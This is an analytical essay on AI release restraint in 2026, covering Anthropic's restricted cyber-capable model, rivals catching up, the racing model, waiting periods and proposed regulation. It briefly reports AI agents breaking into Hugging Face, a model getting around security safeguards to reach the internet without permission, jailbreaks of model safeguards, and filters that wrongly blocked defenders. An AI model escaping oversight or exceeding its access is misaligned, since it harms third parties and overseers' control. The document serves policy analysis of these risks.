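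*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written by Anthropic's own researchers, gives the company's reasons. It describes Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own. Anthropic expected many other models to gain the same ability and wanted defenders to find flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. It wasn't trying to stop the capability from spreading, so the objection that others would soon have it doesn't refute the decision. The objection does make it important to know how long the head start lasted and how well people used it.

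Anthropic's tests included ExploitBench, the set of known Chrome flaws on which OpenAI later tested Astra. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Mythos Preview produced a complete working attack in 56 of 410 attempts. That is only 14%, but an attacker needs just one attempt to succeed.

Apple, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and JPMorganChase were among the companies with access. Fasano and colleagues say that defenders in the programme found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, a count that comes from Anthropic. The benefit to the public depends on how many were serious and how many the software's makers have since fixed.

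A more independent measure comes from a study that compared thirteen large US companies in the programme with 267 Chinese technology firms, which could not join. According to a summary reproduced by Mediafax, the thirteen disclosed about 120% more flaws, or roughly 36 more per company each month on a base of 29. Much of the increase came from the companies' own security teams, which went from finding about 4 flaws a month to 32. Outside researchers who had been looking for flaws in these companies' software in return for rewards moved on to other companies' products, so some of the benefit may have reached firms without access.

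When the researchers compared the thirteen with 26 large companies outside China, the gain shrank to about 40%. This smaller figure is probably the better guide, because those 26 companies are more like the partners. The 26 may also have been using other strong models, in which case the figure measures what Mythos Preview added to the tools already on sale. But Anthropic chose the partners, and may have chosen companies that were already about to search harder. Software makers usually disclose a flaw once they have a fix, so the study comes closer to counting fixes than Anthropic's total, but it doesn't show how many users installed them.

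### Could cheaper models have found the same flaws?

Some security researchers doubted that the programme needed Mythos Preview. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports claims that people could find many of the same kinds of bugs without it. It also reports that the security company Aisle said its own system beat Mythos in several tests. The headline of SecureWorld's *Alert*, a trade-press article, said that GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos at finding bugs.

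If they are right, attackers already had much of the ability that Anthropic was withholding, so keeping the model from the public prevented less harm than it seemed to. Defenders would also have had much of that ability without an invitation to use the model.

One reply is that finding a flaw is different from building an attack that uses it. Anthropic tested whether models could take full control of a program, and GLM-5.2 failed every task in the sample, although GLM-5.3 later succeeded on 4% of them. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed US models. So the claim about finding bugs could be true even if Mythos Preview had a dangerous ability that cheaper models lacked.

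How a cheap model finds the flaw also matters. If the tester shows it the faulty part of a program and asks what is wrong, the model doesn't have to search through millions of lines of code. But a company like Aisle can build software that does much of that search and uses a cheap model only for the last step. Attackers could do the same, so a fair test would compare complete systems at the same price and with the same hints.

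The suspicion that such warnings are advertising applies here too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive acknowledges that people accuse the company of hype when it warns about AI. Outsiders could check more of Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview than of OpenAI's claims about GPT-2, because AISI ran its own tests and the flaws that partners disclosed are public. These results support Anthropic's claim that the model was unusually good at hacking, but they don't show that limiting access was the right response.

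### When others caught up

On April 23, sixteen days after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which also completed AISI's practice attack. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* says AISI took this as a sign that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models.

By that test, Anthropic's lead over its closest rival was about two weeks. The lead was longer on ExploitBench, which gives credit for partial progress: Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7, according to the summary Mediafax reproduces. GPT-5.5 was also a closed model, so its release didn't give every criminal the same ability.

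Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 generally available with safeguards in June 2026, but suspended it worldwide that month after the US government blocked foreign access, according to South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026). With the release, Anthropic had moved from withholding a model to selling one that refuses some requests. This gives far more people access to the model, but its filters can misclassify defenders as attackers. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Claude's filters hindered Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in for this reason.

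Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was a more serious challenge to Anthropic's head start. It appeared in mid-August, a little over four months after Mythos Preview. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 built a complete ExploitBench attack in 50 of 410 attempts, versus 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference small enough to be chance. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but did not work against Claude models with their safeguards on.

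Anthropic had an interest in criticising a cheaper competitor, but Lee and Barry also rank GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for cyber ability. They place it six to seven months behind the best closed models, which suggests that it is less impressive across a range of tests than on ExploitBench.

Z.ai also delayed releasing its weights. It first gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the weights under a permissive licence after two weeks of safety evaluation with those partners.

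### What a month of delay is worth

Suppose important software contains 1,000 serious flaws that a new model can find, and that programmers with access to the model can fix 150 a month. The number left when a rival releases an equally capable model is

1,000 − (flaws fixed per month × months of access).

With a four-month lead, 400 flaws remain, compared with 850 for a one-month lead. The next table changes the other assumptions. All the figures are invented, and defenders are assumed to fix nothing until they have access.

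| Lead | Months defenders have access | Fixed per month | Flaws left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 | 150 | 400 |
| 1 month | 1 | 150 | 850 |
| 4 months | 2, because vetting takes two months | 150 | 700 |
| 2 months | 2 | 300 | 400 |
| 4 months | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Half a month | Half a month | 150 | 925 |

If nobody uses the delay to fix flaws, attackers still find all 1,000 when they catch up. Doubling the rate of fixing has the same benefit as doubling the lead. The half-month row matches Z.ai's delay, which would have been long enough to fix 75 flaws at this rate.

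A developer often can't lengthen its lead, since that depends on its rivals, but it can give more defenders access to the model sooner. However, each extra user might leak the model or misuse it. Wider access also may not speed up fixes if too few people are available to write and test them.

By October 2026 there were signs of such a shortage. So many critical flaws became public that month that people began calling it "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a steep rise in reported vulnerabilities and cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that cyberattack responders were under strain. Lambert takes the strain as a sign that the system is working, since more people are trying to fix things. But the strain also means that giving defenders a better tool for finding flaws might mostly add to the backlog of unfixed ones.

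Counting the remaining flaws can make a short delay look better than it is. Suppose a hospital's systems contain five of the 1,000 flaws and programmers fix them in random order. After four months they have fixed 60%, so the chance that all five of the hospital's flaws are gone is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. After six months they have fixed 90%, and the chance is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The last two months raise the chance far more than the first four, so the difference between Epoch AI's estimates of four and six months could matter a great deal.

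Defenders can do better than fixing flaws in random order if they start with the most dangerous ones, and an attacker who finds a remaining flaw may still face other protections. But a developer shouldn't assume that fixing 60% of flaws prevents 60% of attacks.

### When a fix makes things worse

A security fix protects people only once they install it. Until then it can help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could use published fixes for the Firefox browser to build working attacks before users had received the update.

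In the example, a hospital that installs nothing still has all its flaws after four months, and attackers can now use the fixes to find most of them. A patching campaign can therefore leave slow organisations worse off than before. Hacktron says some systems stay vulnerable for months or years because they depend on old software, can't be switched off for an update or have too few staff to maintain them. An expert quoted by SecureWorld worries most about security cameras, door controls and heating systems, whose owners often don't know which devices they have and seldom update them.

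The developer of a restricted model could get more from its lead by paying for software updates at hospitals and small companies than by finding another thousand flaws. Software makers could also keep the details of a fix private until most users can install it, though this is harder for open-source projects, which work in public.

By late October, Hacktron had seen no convincing public evidence of mass attacks using the PHP flaws, even though many sites were still vulnerable. Hacktron suggests three possible reasons: stolen data is often hard to sell, criminals fear prison, and open models are not yet good enough to adapt the attack to each target. If the last explanation is right, restricting the best models still protects organisations that haven't updated, but only until an open model can adapt the attack. Some attackers are already trying open tools. In August, Axios reported research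 that found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

### Who gets access

In July 2026 more than 70 companies published a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. They argued that defenders need "access to models with comparable capabilities" to their attackers' models, according to CBS News. The signatories included Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which already had access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. A restricted programme naturally starts with large companies whose software is widely used, and their fixes also protect their customers. It does less for an organisation with its own unusual software.

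The letter's argument is convincing for capabilities that attackers already have. When a closed model is well ahead of anything open, publishing its weights would give both sides the tool on the same day. Attackers could use it immediately, while defenders would have to wait for users to install their fixes. Defenders gain more if they get the model first. Their head start could last until further waiting brings few additional repairs, judged by measures such as how many of the partners' most serious flaws users have patched.

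### Adaptation buffers

In 2025 Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, coined the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first developer reaching a capability and that capability becoming widely available. At first only a few companies can afford to build a model with that capability, but the cost of matching it falls quickly. Toner thinks preventing the spread permanently would be unrealistic and require intrusive controls, so she wants society to use the buffer to strengthen its defences.

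On this view, much of what opponents of restraint say is true. The capability will spread, and a developer that pretends otherwise will waste its lead. But the developer also has a reason to wait, provided that somebody is using the time.

The protection from restricting a release ends gradually. A closed rival may catch up first, then an open-weight model that needs expensive hardware, and later a model that runs on an ordinary person's machine. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year. A defence that comes too late to stop well-funded criminals might still stop amateurs.

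Software suits this approach unusually well. The dangerous model can itself find the flaws and often help write the fixes. A company can copy a fix to millions of machines at almost no cost, and even an unfinished effort to fix the flaws does some good.

Biological defences mostly lack these advantages. Learning from a model how someone might make a dangerous virus doesn't provide a vaccine, and sharing the details with thousands of defenders would spread the danger. If a new vaccine and the factories to make it would take three years, a six-month buffer would cover a sixth of the work, and the vaccine would protect nobody until the rest was done. Some measures are faster, such as better screening of synthetic DNA orders, but stockpiles, disease monitoring and cleaner indoor air take years to put in place.

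Governments therefore have to start work on most biological defences before anyone has demonstrated the capability. People who insist on seeing demonstrated danger first could accept this early work more easily than a restriction on a model, because better vaccines and disease monitoring are useful even if the AI threat never arrives.

Researchers can also use a delay to make the models themselves safer. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. A company is unlikely to get that much time by stopping alone, because a rival a few months behind would soon pass it. Project Glasswing could do useful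 work with four months, but a year or two of safety research would probably require several leading companies to slow down together, as Amodei proposes.

### Data that would show what the delay achieved

Anthropic and its partners could answer many of these questions by publishing when someone found each serious flaw, when the maker released a fix, and when half and then 90% of users had installed it. Security researchers could withhold the technical details of unfixed flaws. These dates would replace the invented rate of 150 a month with a real one, and would show whether there are too few people to find flaws, fix them or install the fixes.

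It would still be unclear whether attackers would have found the same flaws. To test this, researchers could give GLM-5.3 the April 2026 versions of the software and see how many of the partners' discoveries it makes without hints. They would have to use flaws that were not public when Z.ai trained the model, since otherwise it might reproduce them from its training data. If it found most of them, and users had already installed the fixes, the head start prevented a lot of possible attacks. If it found few, the programme improved the software but gave little protection against attackers using this model.

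Researchers could run the same test with the cheap models that were on sale in April. This would settle much of the argument about whether defenders needed Mythos Preview, especially if they gave every system the same budget and counted false alarms, which take up programmers' time.

Investigators would also need to record which flaws attackers used after August and whether those attackers used an open-weight model. If most attacks relied on flaws that already had fixes, getting people to install updates faster would have prevented more harm than a longer delay. If attackers mostly used flaws that nobody had fixed, the case for giving defenders more time with the next model would be stronger.

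## Whether rivals and governments follow

A company that holds back a model alone usually gains a few months of delay. A longer delay requires its rivals to hold back too, by choice or because a government makes them. In 2026 AI companies copied some of each other's safety practices, but mostly ones that did little to weaken their competitive position. The US government forced a leading model offline, but it used export law and did not cite a published capability threshold.

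### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman use a simple model to explain why competing developers might take too little care. Several teams race to build the first AI powerful enough to determine everything that follows. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of care between 0 and 1. Care slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus care. The chance of a disaster is 1 minus the winner's level of care.

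A team that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster gives everyone 0. If a rival wins safely, each losing team gets 1 − e, where e measures how hostile the teams are. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows that the leader is ahead by D. If the leader takes care s, the runner-up can overtake it by taking slightly less than s − D, which is then also the runner-up's expected payoff. If the runner-up accepts defeat, it can expect s × (1 − e). Overtaking pays if s − D is greater than s × (1 − e), so the most care the leader can take without provoking its rival is

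s = D / e,

up to the maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, the leader takes care of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If e is 0.4, its care rises to 0.5. If e is 0.2 or less, the leader can be as careful as possible.

Extra teams increase the danger because the top two are then likely to be closer in capability. Knowledge of the teams' capabilities also increases it, which surprised the three researchers. The table shows the average chance of disaster if capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

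| Teams | Hostility (e) | Nobody knows any team's capability, even its own | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

Two mildly hostile teams take full safety precautions if neither knows who is ahead, because cutting precautions would certainly make a victory more dangerous and might not be needed to win. Once they can see that the race is close, the leader has to cut precautions to stay ahead.

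The model assumes that a single winner determines the outcome, that each team chooses how careful to be only once, and that the teams can't make agreements. Real companies release AI systems repeatedly, sell them alongside their rivals' and can change course after seeing what a rival does. They may also lose customers if a careless release goes wrong. The model therefore fits a final race to build AI that can build its own successors better than it fits the ordinary release of a hacking tool.

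The model also considers only what teams know about capability, and leaves out whether a team can check how careful its rivals are. Competitors can see from OpenAI's published perplexity scores how close the race is, which in this model could make matters worse. If an outside evaluator confirmed that a rival's safeguards were real, a company might be more willing to slow down.

### What rivals did in 2026

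After Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April, OpenAI at first took the opposite approach and released GPT-5.5. But it first released GPT-5.6 in June to "a small group of trusted partners", and in September it restricted most of Astra's offensive cyber abilities to vetted users. Anthropic may have made restricted release easier to copy by showing that it could work, but OpenAI had other reasons to adopt it. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026), and its own framework already called for stronger safeguards on a model like Astra.

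The best evidence that one company influenced another comes from September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed three steps for slowing AI development. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access as employees, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. He committed Anthropic to the first step without waiting for anyone else. He thought some forms of the second would be legally difficult and need government support.

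Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that he agreed "with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" and supported giving evaluators access, as Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports. OpenAI then made the same commitment. Coincidence is unlikely, because a rival adopted a specific practice and named the proposal it was answering. OpenAI also had other reasons to do so, since its agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier and outside evaluators might help it regain trust. Giving evaluators access is also far less of a burden than delaying a model.

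Other companies' responses are weaker evidence. Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. But he also suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down together, so he was hardly following Amodei's lead. OpenAI paused in September because of its own accident, rather than to imitate a competitor. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the pause came after one of OpenAI's models got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

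Google seems to have kept up its pace. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan blog post hostile to Amodei's proposals, counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. According to the post, Google says the last one, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on November 29 Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's leap in ability. Google may have taken unannounced precautions, but it gave no sign of waiting for the companies that had called for a slowdown.

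Those companies also kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes later. In November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public and Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations. Dianne Penn, who manages product for Anthropic's research, told CNBC that the company had "called for pacing, not pausing".

On November 30 Anthropic and OpenAI both published essays calling for limits on AI development. OpenAI's appeared later in the day. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* notes that it built on Jakub Pachocki's perplexity proposal from eight days before, so OpenAI was already working on the idea, whatever prompted it to publish that day. According to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, OpenAI said shared standards would allow progress "without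 putting those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage". This suggests that OpenAI expects caution to set it back against its rivals.

This is roughly what the racing model predicts. Amodei says leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which leaves each of them little time for extra care before a rival catches up. None of these cases shows a company delaying a model because a rival had delayed one.

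### Anthropic's announcement of November 30

In its own essay, Anthropic announced several concrete steps. It moved the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and Amodei said it would wait longer if its safety and security progress was not good enough by then. The company would use the time to improve the models' alignment and protect their weights from theft.

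Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models because the classifiers that detect misuse were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The problem was therefore partly the gap between what the models could do and how well Anthropic could control their use, which a capability threshold is supposed to detect.

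Constantin reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards. More than 100 others were now moving, including several of the most senior people working on capabilities. The company said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. According to Freedom Bunker, the Responsible Scaling Officer must approve a risk assessment before a more powerful training run begins.

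Anthropic's newest rule applies to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable, though it may still use it for alignment, security and safety work. Amodei called the waiting period an experiment, said it might get longer, and asked Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

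He had new evidence for his concern. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that in November METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to the blog Tech Trenches, the range was 1.3 to 3 times, and METR thought AI itself probably accounted for around 80% of the speed-up. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

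Constantin adds that, weeks before the essay, Anthropic had said it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Its conditional commitments on "highly capable" models therefore now seem relevant. But those commitments require a delay only if Anthropic has a significant lead or all its comparable competitors are careful, and Amodei presented the delay as a voluntary choice. Rivals would therefore still have to guess what Anthropic will do next.

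### What a waiting period does

A wait of 14 days doesn't slow research by 14 days, because researchers can keep using the older model. Suppose the next model would take 120 days of work with the old model's help. If the new model's help would cut this to N days, and the company has to wait w days before using it, the work takes

N + w × (1 − N/120) days.

The table compares a new model that helps only a little more than the old one with a model that doubles the pace. The figures are invented.

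| Wait before using the new model | New model would cut the work to 100 days | New model would cut the work to 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 days | 60 days |
| 14 days | 102 days | 67 days |
| 60 days | 110 days | 90 days |
| 90 days | 115 days | 105 days |

Anthropic's own rule would delay it by between two days and a week. The 90-day rule would remove three-quarters of the time saved in both cases, so it slows research most when each model greatly speeds up the next. This is the sense in which the wait acts like a control rod in a nuclear reactor, as Amodei describes it.

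Even so, the next model would arrive sooner than it would have with the old model's help alone. That supports a criticism reported in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), in which Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI called the proposed waits "too fast" and said nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The wait would be useful mainly for studying the new model before it helps to build another. Whether two weeks is enough depends on how quickly evaluators can work, and some of the most important tests, such as laboratory trials in biology, take months.

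### Checking a delay from outside

Tech Trenches, a blog whose author works with AI coding tools every day, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. Anthropic also decides for itself when it has done enough to resume. The blog points out that Amodei's essay doesn't say who will check compliance with the 14-day rule or log the jobs that use the new model. Anthropic draws the line between capability research and exempt safety research, although much of the work could serve both.

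There is some independent reason to believe that the delay happened. On October 26, in the document that US companies file before selling shares to the public, Anthropic said it had postponed pretraining a new model "for more than a month". A false statement there could have legal consequences, so the blog's author accepts that Anthropic moved something. But the filing also shows that Anthropic was announcing an existing delay on November 30, eleven days after its shares began trading.

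The critics also say that customers saw little change, since Anthropic had released two major models three weeks before. Delaying a training run affects sales only much later. Amodei replies that six weeks is "very substantial" when US companies are so close together. It would be about half of a three-month lead. Anthropic may have lost less than six weeks, because it continued its smaller research projects and could start the large run with better methods.

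Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but that doesn't settle whether the delay was costly. Tech Trenches notes that a major index was adding the company at that day's close, so many funds had to buy its shares whatever they thought of the delay.

Embedded evaluators could answer much of this criticism. Anthropic has let in people from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. They could record the planned start of a training run in advance, confirm from computing logs when it began, and check which projects used a new model during its first 14 days. They could then report publicly whether Anthropic had kept to its rules, without revealing how it trains its models.

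METR's report shows that outside evaluators can learn something important, but its redactions show how much a company can still limit what they tell the public. Mowshowitz praises the commitments from Anthropic and OpenAI but says that neither has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators would be most useful to rivals if they could say which checks a company had refused. A competitor deciding whether to slow down needs to know that the other company has slowed down too, and a partial inspection may not persuade it.

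### What a binding rule would change

In the racing model, a leader takes less care because a rival might take even less. A rule that sets a minimum for everyone removes part of that threat. Suppose hostility is at its maximum and an American leader is 0.1 ahead of its closest American rival and 0.4 ahead of a foreign team. Without a rule, the leader takes care of 0.1. If a US law makes both American teams take care of at least 0.3, the leader can raise its own care to 0.4, because the American rival cannot go below 0.3 and the foreign team is too far behind.

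The chance of disaster falls from 90% to 60%. But if the law requires a care level of 0.6, the foreign team can overtake both American teams with a care level just under 0.2, and the chance of disaster is a little over 80%. A national rule can therefore make a country's companies much more careful, but only up to a limit that depends on their lead over developers the rule doesn't bind.

Existing rules do much less than this. Several require companies to say what they will do at a threshold, but let the companies choose the threshold and the response.

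| Rule | What it requires | Whether it can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish and follow a framework that sets out their thresholds for catastrophic risk and their safeguards. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model. | No, but the state can seek fines of up to $1 million for each violation. |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Largely the same, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious safety incidents. | No, but the state can seek fines. |
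| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Companies that sign it must define levels of risk in advance, and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risk acceptable. | Not by itself, but under the AI Act the European Commission can make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Six companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. | No. It is voluntary. |

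Under SB 53, if a company's published framework says it will withhold models above some threshold and it releases one anyway, California can seek a fine of up to $1 million. That is very little for a company whose product might earn billions. The company can also change the framework before the release, as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change within 30 days.

Companies can also limit their legal exposure by writing a separate policy to comply with the law. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a "Frontier Compliance Framework" for SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. A promise that appears only in the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy may therefore have no legal force, even though that is the policy the public and rivals pay attention to.

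New York's legislature originally passed a stronger bill, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state dropped that prohibition when it amended the law to resemble California's. Of the four rules, only the EU's lets a regulator, the European Commission, take a model off the market. The Commission would still need grounds to act, and its order wouldn't prevent the company from training the model or selling it elsewhere.

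The Associated Press reported the terms of the White House Accord when President Trump and the companies signed it in September. According to Amodei, the accord also advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators. He welcomed it, but argues that a single company could endanger the public by backing out of its voluntary commitments (InfoCom, *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων*, 2026). The argument is strongest for a danger like an engineered virus, where one release could do the damage.

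### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government had already restricted access to AI models without any of these rules. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend foreign access to it and to Claude Mythos 5, the more powerful underlying model. Under the order, any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, needed an export licence to use either model, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026).

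The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to The Geek's *Claude Fable 5 возвращается*. Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (2026) reports that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone and called the order disproportionate.

Officials' concern about Fable 5's strong hacking abilities was part of the reason, along with doubts that its safeguards would hold. NDTV Profit reports that Commerce cited national security concerns about possible jailbreaks, after a company that CNN identified as Amazon had found a way around the safeguards. The *Wall Street Journal*, as relayed by The Geek, said officials feared that the model could give answers useful for cyberattacks. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was.

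The public has little evidence to judge that disagreement by. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, says the department never explained the controls. Anthropic was also in a legal fight with the government at the time, because the defence secretary had labelled it a supply chain risk in March. Without a stated threshold or published test results, outsiders can't easily rule out that the order was retaliation, though the legal fight doesn't show that it was.

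Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day. It restored Mythos 5 only to vetted US organisations. Politico reported that Anthropic had agreed to do more to detect risks, cooperate with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. Neither side described any technical changes, so it is unclear whether the model was safer in July than in June.

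The episode bears on both disputes about thresholds. Officials acted after a way around the safeguards had been demonstrated, but they only anticipated the harm. They also restricted one company's models while its rivals kept selling theirs, and critics complained that this gave Chinese open-weight developers time to catch up. The government's later request to OpenAI about GPT-5.6 made the treatment of US companies less unfair. OpenAI complied, but said that such oversight "should not become the long-term default".

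### Amodei's five principles

On June 10, two days before the Fable 5 order, Amodei asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In his November essay, he argues that this power should also cover training and use inside a company. He proposes five principles for a federal law.

Developers would have to assess the risks before they train a new frontier model, start using it internally, or sell it. They would disclose serious incidents to the public and share more sensitive material with evaluators or regulators. These requirements would cover unreleased models like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

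Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test the models. The tests would focus on biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other national security risks, and would include attempts to steal the company's weights and secrets. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, the government could block a release, an internal deployment or a training run if the risk was unacceptable, but it would have to follow a defined administrative process. The Fable 5 order shows why companies might want such a process.

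The third principle would make embedded evaluators compulsory, following the example of supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee. The fourth is the wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, before a new model can help build its successors.

The last principle, pacing the frontier, comes closest to turning capability thresholds into law. Johnson reports that Amodei is open to two approaches. The government could limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research, or it could block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers the thresholds because they reward a company for inventing better safeguards. A cap on computing power would restrict careful and careless companies equally.

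He suggests that a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, could decide when a pause is warranted. This would take the decision away from companies that lose money by stopping, but it would not make the threshold easier to measure. The agency would face the same inconclusive biology trials and saturated cyber tests as the companies, so Congress would have to choose whether a pause requires evidence of danger or only a failure to rule it out. The demand for "corresponding improvements in safety" leaves that choice open.

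Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stronger rules in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed the law. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. He has less faith in the risk assessments, because he doesn't see how to specify a report that a determined company couldn't game. He also says the proposed tests need a way to force companies to act on the results.

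### Whether Anthropic means it

Some critics like the principles but doubt the company. On October 16 Politico reported that Anthropic had been promoting a draft federal bill in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department seek a halt to a model, and the department would have needed to persuade a federal judge. The risk would have had to be imminent and large enough to cause more than a billion dollars in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

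That comes close to requiring demonstrated danger, which conflicts with the early action Amodei now recommends. The draft would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Two days after the full text surfaced, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would update this part.

Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research organisation LawAI, called the November essay very good but said that Anthropic had lobbied for exactly one federal bill, which did none of what the essay describes. He predicts that the company will keep opposing strong legislation, and suggests that somebody write the bill Amodei outlined and ask Anthropic to support it publicly, which would be a fair test. Amodei has said that getting such a law passed will be one of his top priorities. The new Congress will give him an opportunity, since Democratic leaders have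 promised to make AI regulation a priority after winning a majority.

### Incumbents and China

Industry leaders can often afford regulation better than new companies. Amodei's law would apply only to developers at or near the frontier, so it would spare most small companies. But a company trying to reach the frontier would have to pay for the same tests and evaluators as Anthropic, which has just raised more than $81 billion from investors. A waiting period could also protect whichever company is ahead when the law takes effect, although it would delay that company's next model too.

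Dave Karpf raised a version of this objection in September in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agrees that competition pushes AI companies towards carelessness but asks why they should be allowed to police themselves, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its CEO, proposed slowing it down. This is a better argument against letting Anthropic write the rules than against having rules. A regulator could charge fees according to revenue, or pay for the tests itself, without lowering the safety standard.

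Hot Air argues that the evaluators would come from a network of organisations with financial and personal ties to Anthropic. The framework Anthropic published in June partly addresses this. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it would require evaluators with no financial ties to the developer and a system for rating and assigning them, so that a company couldn't pick the most lenient. Personal ties are harder to avoid because so few people can do the work.

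Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, worries more about the regulator. Freedom Bunker reports his complaint that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but never discusses how to control the officials who could switch it off. A legal process with published reasons and a right of appeal would address some of this concern, but it would take time, and an agency might need to stop a dangerous training run within hours. Congress could let the agency act at once and require it to justify the order within a few days.

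Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulators can't yet reliably tell which models will be dangerous. They fear that companies would continue dangerous work "with a stamp of approval" from regulators. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive regulations. A ban avoids judging models one at a time, but officials would still need a way to decide which systems it covers.

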